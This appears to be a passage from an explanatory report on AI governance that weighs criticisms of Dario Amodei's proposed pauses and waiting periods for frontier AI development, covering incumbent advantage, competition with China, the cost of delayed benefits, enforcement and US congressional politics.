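Some critics suspect that the leading firms want to protect themselves. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an antitrust exemption a ruse. A slowdown that applies equally to everyone tends to keep the current leaders ahead. Amodei's rules would spare small companies, but a growing firm would have to pay the full cost of testing and evaluators just as it began to threaten the leaders. This is a stronger argument against letting the firms write their own agreement than against a law, because a public agency could at least consider newcomers and customers.

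Foreign rivals might not slow down. Amodei thinks American firms are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of China's, so two 90-day halts could use up a six-month lead. The proposed waiting period would reduce the lead by less, since firms could keep doing research with older models. Amodei also wants tighter controls on chip exports to slow Chinese developers. Trump, however, says the contest with China has no "second place", and he has agreed with China only on a channel for handling AI incidents.

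Delay also postpones AI's benefits. Amodei's father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. Suppose better AI would save a million lives a year, so that a three-month delay would lead to 250,000 more deaths. If a catastrophe would kill a billion people, the delay would save lives on balance only if it reduced the chance of catastrophe by more than one in 4,000. Nobody knows whether a particular delay would reduce the risk that much, and a delay that firms did not use for safety work might not reduce it at all.

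Any of these rules could also fail for lack of enforcement. A fine of $1 billion would hardly deter a firm that expected to gain $10 billion by breaking the waiting period, so regulators would need the power to stop the training run. Terry (2026) reports in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* that Amodei's proposals have had a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic. Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January 2027, but a federal law would still need either the signature of a president who has promised never to "stifle" AI or a two-thirds vote in each house to override his veto. States can act without either, and Amodei wants any federal law to leave them free to set stricter rules in most areas.
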